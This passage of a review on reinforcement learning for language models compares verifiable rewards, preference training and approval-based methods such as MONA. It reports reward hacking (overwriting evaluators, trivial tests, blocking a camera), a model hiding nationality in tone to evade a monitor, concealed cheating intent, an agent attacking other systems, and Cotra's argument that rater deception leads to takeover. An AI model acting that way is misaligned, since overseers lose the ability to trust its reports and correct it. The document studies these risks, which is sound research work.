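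Some human labelling therefore remains. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the method needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", a phrase that doesn't specify how many. DeepSeek also has to curate the rubrics. People now compare fewer individual responses, but the criteria they choose affect far more responses than any single label would.

### A pipeline without RLHF

The software company JetBrains used only verifiable rewards in the reinforcement learning of its coding model, Mellum 2. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that they chose RLVR because every training prompt had a clear check that a program could run, so they could avoid training a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the useful signal. The prompts, about 260,000 in total, covered code, mathematics, tool use, following instructions, reasoning and knowledge.

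This description is slightly oversimplified, because the checking system also includes a language model that grades free-form outputs. That model counts as a verifier only when it has a reference answer to compare them with.

JetBrains also encoded a preference about style as a rule. The version of Mellum 2 meant to answer directly had begun to think aloud, often using words such as "wait" and "hmm". The researchers lowered the reward for a correct answer according to how many of these words it contained. Near the end of training, mathematics responses contained an average of 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The penalty needed no reward model because the unwanted behaviour was easy to recognise from a list of words.

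Training raised the score of the version that answers directly from 43.1% to 66.3% on a test of using tools over several turns, and from 29.9% to 41.7% on recent AIME problems. Its conversation scores changed little. Its win rate against an older Qwen model on JetBrains' own prompts rose from 66.7% to 68.1%, while its score on MixEval, a broader test, fell from 62.9% to 62.2%.

Safety got worse on HarmBench, a test made up of requests for dangerous help. The share of harmful responses rose from 8.4% to 23.1%, and from 12.2% to 20.6% in the version that reasons before answering. Kojic and colleagues connect this to preference training's tendency to weaken refusals, but their pipeline had no preference training. A simpler explanation is that none of the six task areas rewarded refusing a harmful request, and with no KL penalty, there was little to preserve the earlier safety training.

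Verifiable rewards can close some of this gap. One teacher model for Nemotron 3 Ultra learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, such as an order to send out private data. A program checked whether the model had carried out the attacker's instructions. Mellum 2's decline may therefore be due more to which tasks JetBrains included than to the type of reward.

### How much computing reinforcement learning uses

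In early 2025, reinforcement learning added little compute to pretraining. Lambert compares the two for three models in graphics processing unit (GPU) hours.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
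| Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

The figure for Inkling 2 Small is an estimate because Thinking Machines published the length of pretraining but not the number of GPUs. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because much of its time goes into generating responses, which uses the chips less fully than pretraining does.

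Lambert also reproduces a chart of estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It shows pretraining falling from 67% of their computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. Lambert took the chart from a news site rather than from either company. The estimates don't separate training on verifiable rewards from training on preferences. Lambert says large current runs train agents across about a million environments. This suggests that tasks with automatic checks take much of the computing, but Lambert doesn't give their share.

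### What the largest developers disclose

In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI confirmed that it combines several rewards but did not give their weights. Lambert, an outside researcher, lists the latest GPT models among those that merge specialist models through distillation, but he does not name the teachers or give their shares.

Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking confirm that the company trains on tasks with automatic checks. But neither the experiments nor its constitution for Claude gives the proportions of training that use these checks, human preferences or model judges. SemiAnalysis's chart of rough compute estimates covers only the other two companies, so even those estimates are missing for Google.

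Outsiders therefore know that these developers can use much the same methods as NVIDIA and DeepSeek, but not how much each method contributes to a particular model. An alignment teacher has a 20% share in Nemotron 3.5 Super, but outsiders can't assume a similar share in Claude, GPT or Gemini.

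## Whether training on approval is safer than training on results

Most of these pipelines reward an agent for what it achieves, such as a repaired program or a correct answer. Some AI safety researchers would rather reward each action based on whether people approve of it in advance. Others think this would limit what AI can do and teach it to please its judges.

Approval here means a judgement of a proposed action by an overseer (a person, or a model acting for one) who doesn't yet know its results. The distinction between approval and results doesn't quite match the one between preference rewards and verifiable rewards, because a preference reward can depend on results, as when a customer rates a television after a month of use.

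### The argument for approval

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes such an agent as one that takes the action its human operator would consider best on reflection. A chess program built this way would play the moves its operator thinks are good and pass over a winning move the operator couldn't appreciate.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, make a similar case on behalf of the research organisation Ought. They compare two advisers on business decisions. One is trained on whether earlier decisions made money, and the other on decisions that a supervisor, with help from AI tools, judged good beforehand.

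The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on results makes an agent more likely to do whatever produced good measured results.
2. Some effective ways of producing those results are ones people would reject if they understood them.
3. People can judge proposed actions well enough to avoid rewarding these.
4. Developers should therefore reward actions that people approve of in advance, and keep the results out of the reward.

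The first two premises have good evidence behind them. Models have learned to overwrite the function that evaluates their code, and one of Anthropic's experimental models attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect worse from more capable systems. Nobody can measure whether an action will have side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so developers reward a measurable substitute. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that an agent will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to raise the measure.

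The third premise is harder to defend, but it requires only that harmful actions don't look better to the overseer than the alternatives. The overseer doesn't have to recognise every harmful action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical agent that earns money by sending malicious software, which a scanner catches. If the agent is rewarded for profit, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who has never thought about compression would see no benefit in compressing the file, so an agent trained on approval would gain nothing by doing it.

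Training on approval also works for tasks that have no results to learn from, such as forecasting the next thirty years. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

They concede that training on results would almost always do better on any single measure. They hope developers will learn to build good enough systems by training on approval before they need them.

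### The case for learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that training on human approval, which they call "human prejudgement", limits an agent to strategies its raters already appreciate. Their example of a system that goes further is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

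People can also approve of bad ideas. Silver and Sutton observe that an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Better raters from that time would not have helped much, because progress required experiments whose results could contradict the experts.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes basing rewards on what happens in the world, such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate change. People can supply these rewards too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

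One safety argument for training on results is that an agent trained on approval can benefit from making a plan sound good, while a persuasive description doesn't change a result such as an exam score. People in Liang's simulated shop had fewer regrets when the assistant had trained on ratings given after the outcome. Wen's evaluators became easier to mislead when a model trained against a judge that couldn't check its claims.

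Supporters of training on approval and supporters of training on results worry about different mistakes. Suppose an agent can choose among three plans. A familiar plan is worth 5, and a strange one is worth 10. The third does harm but tampers with the measurement so that it reads 12. Rewarding the measured result selects the third plan. Rewarding approval selects the familiar one if that is the only plan the overseer understands. Approval prevents the harm here, but the agent achieves only half of what it could have.

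### Whether people could correct a bad reward

Silver and Sutton accept that agents pursuing long-term goals would leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that reasoning unlike a human's could be harder to interpret. As a safeguard, they propose a reward that people can adjust. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network would compute a reward from signals such as heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's satisfaction would change how the network combines them. They suggest that people could use this kind of feedback to correct a reward for making paperclips long before the agent used up the Earth's resources.

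Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to manipulate or force the user into reporting satisfaction. Adjusting the weights on these signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

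Byrnes agrees that trial and error works today. Developers train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like it. But an agent that plans well enough would treat being switched off or retrained as an obstacle to plan around, perhaps by hiding its intentions. The OpenAI model that stopped revealing its intention to cheat is a limited example because it had only learned to avoid a penalty, which is much less than planning to resist its developers.

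Byrnes's argument concerns future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement. In the same essay, he treats friendly behaviour in the language models of early 2025 as some evidence of real friendliness, because those models got most of their habits from human text. This evidence may be weaker now that some developers use more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, although the amount of computing doesn't show where a model's motives come from.

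### How human feedback could reward deception

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made the best-known argument that human feedback could itself produce a dangerous model. Her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* assumes that companies are racing to build very capable AI, that they can get there by training on human feedback across many kinds of task, and that they take only fairly basic safety measures. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

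1. A very capable model would understand that people are training it and how they decide on rewards.
2. Raters make mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty.
3. Training therefore favours a model that does whatever earns the most reward over one that is always honest.
4. The first model would behave well while people could correct it, but would have reason to take control once they couldn't.

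Suppose raters can be fooled on 2% of tasks, where a deceptive answer scores 1 and an honest one scores 0. On all other tasks, an honest answer scores 1. A model that is always honest averages 0.98, while one that deceives only on the 2% averages 1. If raters learn to catch the deception on half of those tasks and score honest answers there as 1, the honest model's average rises to 0.99. The other model can switch to honest answers on the tasks where it would now be caught and still average 1, so better rating halves its advantage but doesn't remove it.

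Several experiments support the earlier premises. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut much less often when a prompt said it was being tested, which suggests models can recognise how people are judging them. The reward model for Claude 2 often scored a persuasive falsehood above a correction when the misconception was hard to spot. Anthropic's reward-seeking model misbehaved where doing so would earn reward, but behaved well where no grader was apparent.

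The last premise has less support. Qi and colleagues found no sign that this model pursued reward beyond the current task, and taking control from people would require a longer-term goal.

One objection is that such training could teach a model something other than earning the most reward. A model that starts out honest may stay honest if deception increases reward on only a few tasks, especially if it rarely tries deception on them. GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples. However, a long training run gives even rare deceptions many chances to appear, and each one that earns reward makes further deception more likely.

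Another objection is that developers now do more than Cotra assumed. They use critics to help raters, train on varied safety prompts and monitor models for cheating. But Cotra predicted takeover only without specific countermeasures, as her title states. It is still an open question whether current countermeasures are enough for a much more capable model.

The argument also doesn't show that checks are safer than approval. A model that exploits gaps in a test suite earns more reward than one that always solves the task, and so does a model that exploits a rater's mistakes.

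### Optimising one step at a time

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method tries to keep the benefits of approval while removing one way to exploit it. An agent often works in steps, receiving a response or a reward after each one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action for all the rewards that come after it:

value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

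An early action can therefore gain value by setting up a reward hack that pays off later. MONA leaves out the later rewards and replaces them with the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval

MONA optimises each action only for the short term, and any foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model of the problem, an agent choosing an action this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current action, so MONA does nothing to prevent flattery in a single reply.

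In the first of three experiments on MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the total reward is 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.1 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests trivial.

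After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests. Both agents had received the same rewards for each step, so those rewards alone were not enough to prevent the hack. The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, which made the setup somewhat artificial.

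In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that income minus expenses predicted the right label 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

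The ordinary agent scored higher than that and almost never triggered a monitor for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and to use that tone when making the decision. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4.

The monitor may have had little to do with this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but weaker evidence that the agent learned them to evade a monitor.

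The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the original data, ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, while MONA led to the hack 0% of the time and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. MONA also worked on an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so its success didn't depend on the agent never discovering the hack.

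### How approval can let results back in

The outcome depended on how the researchers produced the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, they rated each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy's decision was right, so approval now depended on results. The agent was still optimising one step at a time, but it relearned the hack of conveying nationality through tone, because this led the frozen copy to make the "right" decision.

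Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer rates an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts whether it would help the agent finish the task | The overseer may misjudge it |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that a hack produces it |
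| Finishes the task and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment and uses the result | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues, whose method shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge. Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight will be safer for very capable agents, with other methods used to deal with flattery. Both findings can be right, because knowing the outcome helped raters when an assistant lied about a television's features but made a hack possible again when an agent could pass hidden signals between steps. A developer would need to know which problem is more likely for a given agent.

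### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how well people can judge actions they couldn't have devised. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing it, and OpenAI's CriticGPT found errors that human raters had missed. But experienced researchers often disagreed about which of two AI safety proposals was better, and approval that unreliable would be a weak guide to which research an agent should do.

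Approval doesn't have to be perfect. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the overseer's ratings. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could do the task properly if it was trained to look a suitable number of steps ahead, but training it to look too far ahead brought back the hack. Random noise is easier to handle than consistent errors, which an agent can learn to exploit. Developers hope that AI assistants will help overseers keep up. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this is unlikely to help with the next kind of AI. Nobody has tested either prediction on an agent whose plans are beyond the best experts.

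If reward hacking spreads to other behaviour, every unnoticed hack makes training on results more dangerous. Experiments by Anthropic and UK AISI found different amounts of spread. Training on approval also carries this risk, because agents can exploit raters too. Heath cites work by Denison and colleagues in which language models went from sycophancy to subtler forms of tampering with their reward. Developers may also be able to limit the spread without giving up training on results, for example with inoculation prompting.

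It is still unclear how much training on approval would reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it, because no overseer would have approved it. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting for this reason. He thinks very capable AI will probably need long-term goals, though he wishes it didn't.

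In theory, an agent can lose little performance by training on approval instead of results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval ratings correctly measure how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can earn more by finding actions that the expert rates highly but wouldn't have chosen. With perfect ratings, it can match the best possible agent.

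The practical problem with training on approval is that ratings are imperfect, and Heath's pilot study is an early attempt to measure the effect. Heath replaced exact approval with two classifiers, one predicting whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval.

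This doesn't show that learned approval is either safe or useless. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. Heath notes that an agent failing at everything has no opportunity to hack. Building the second classifier also required knowing what the hack looked like, while much of MONA's appeal is that the overseer doesn't need to know this.

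Experiments on process supervision offer limited reassurance that training on approval won't make models less capable. In Uesato's study, models trained on steps and models trained on final answers had similar error rates on school mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that rewarding steps might make models more capable and better aligned, but added that nobody knew whether this would hold beyond mathematics. Those experiments also had answer keys, which made it easy to check whether the approved steps led to correct answers.

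Training on approval instead of results probably sacrifices more performance when the measure of results is good. In the first MONA experiment, approval improved the code because the tests that determined the reward were easy to corrupt. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, training on approval would lose moves like AlphaGo's move 37 and prevent very little harm.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitors. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes their general advice look weaker, because the agents had already reached another company's systems. But MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps per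 task, while a modern agent may take thousands. A developer would have to choose steps small enough that an overseer could judge each one and no single step could do unacceptable damage.
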